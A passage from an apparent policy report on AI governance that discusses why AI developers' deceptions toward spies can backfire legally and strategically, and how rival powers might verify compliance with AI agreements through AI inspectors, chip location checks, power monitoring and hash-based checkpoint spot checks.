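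The hypothetical government that starts at 20% shows how lying can hurt a developer. Suppose it thinks a developer is five times as likely to deny that its project is a bid for dominance when the denial is true as when it is false. The denial lowers the government's estimate to 5%, below the 10% threshold. But if the government has already caught the developer lying, it ignores the denial and its estimate stays at 20%. The developer has lost its simplest way to prevent an attack, and can't easily regain it by telling the truth.

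A false statement meant for spies also reaches investors. If investors buy shares because a company claims to have a data center that is really a decoy, the company may have committed fraud, whatever its reason for lying. Understating a model's abilities could likewise mislead shareholders into selling.

Regulators read the same announcements, and all three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, but a deliberate deception could hardly qualify. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $3 million for each one after the first. The bans don't cover every false launch date, but a developer that tried to confuse a spy by lying about a model's dangerous ability would probably break them.

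Some decoys avoid most of these problems because only an intruder will find them. For example, a fake weights file that triggers an alarm sits inside the developer's network, where the public won't see it. The developer should list such files in the register its auditors use, so that the auditors don't mistake one for the real model.

### Proving compliance without revealing the model

Inspections could calm rivals, but an inspector with full access could also steal secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the inspector be an AI system that both sides have approved beforehand. It would check a data center's code and commands on-site against the agreed limits and report only whether the site complied. The system would never leave the building, whereas a human inspector might remember a secret method and repeat it at home.

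Keeping a report short limits how much it can leak. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so daily answers for a year carry 365 bits, while a one-terabyte weights file contains 8 trillion bits. Such answers could not leak the weights, but a single "no" could still reveal that the developer had started something the other side feared.

Other proposals check the machines or the record of their work. In *location verification*, a chip helps prove roughly where it is, so that a government can account for its chips without revealing what they compute. Attestation, which can help protect encrypted weights, could also show an inspector which program a server is running. A power meter requires no access to the model, and in simulations a program has recognized training runs well from power readings.

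A developer could also prove what it did by means of a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can rebuild the file from it. The check might work as follows:

1. During training, the developer gives the inspectors a hash of each checkpoint, but not the checkpoint itself.
2. After the run, the inspectors choose some stretches between checkpoints at random.
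3. The developer's own machines repeat those stretches in a secured room, using the training data and settings that it declared.
4. The inspectors learn only whether each result agrees with the checkpoint whose hash they already hold.

A 90-day run with a checkpoint every three hours has 720 stretches between checkpoints. If 5% of them didn't match the declaration, inspectors who checked 60 at random would find at least one mismatch about 95% of the time. But repeating 60 stretches takes as much computation as seven and a half days of the original run, which adds about 8% to the developer's computing.

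The repetition also has to produce the same result, which is difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are non-deterministic, meaning that the same program can give slightly different numbers each time. Inspectors would have to agree in advance how small a difference to accept, or engineers would have to make training exactly repeatable, which might slow it down.

Rival powers have not yet used any of these methods to police an agreement between them. Hendrycks and colleagues call AI inspectors "speculative but increasingly plausible", and Hendrycks and Khoja describe later work on verification as early but promising. Arnold worries that the tools may not be ready until AI has already passed the thresholds they were meant to guard. The two sides would also have to agree on who builds the inspector, and each would need its own experts to check that the inspector neither spies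 for the other side nor hides violations.

Even a perfect check of a declared data center wouldn't prove that a country had no others. Inspectors would also need satellite images, intelligence and records of chip sales, and estimates for hidden sites are still very uncertain. An agreement would also have to limit something that inspectors can measure. They can count chips and operations, but a limit on operations has to fall over time, because better methods get the same abilities from less computation. Nobody can yet reliably measure a model's abilities before it is finished.
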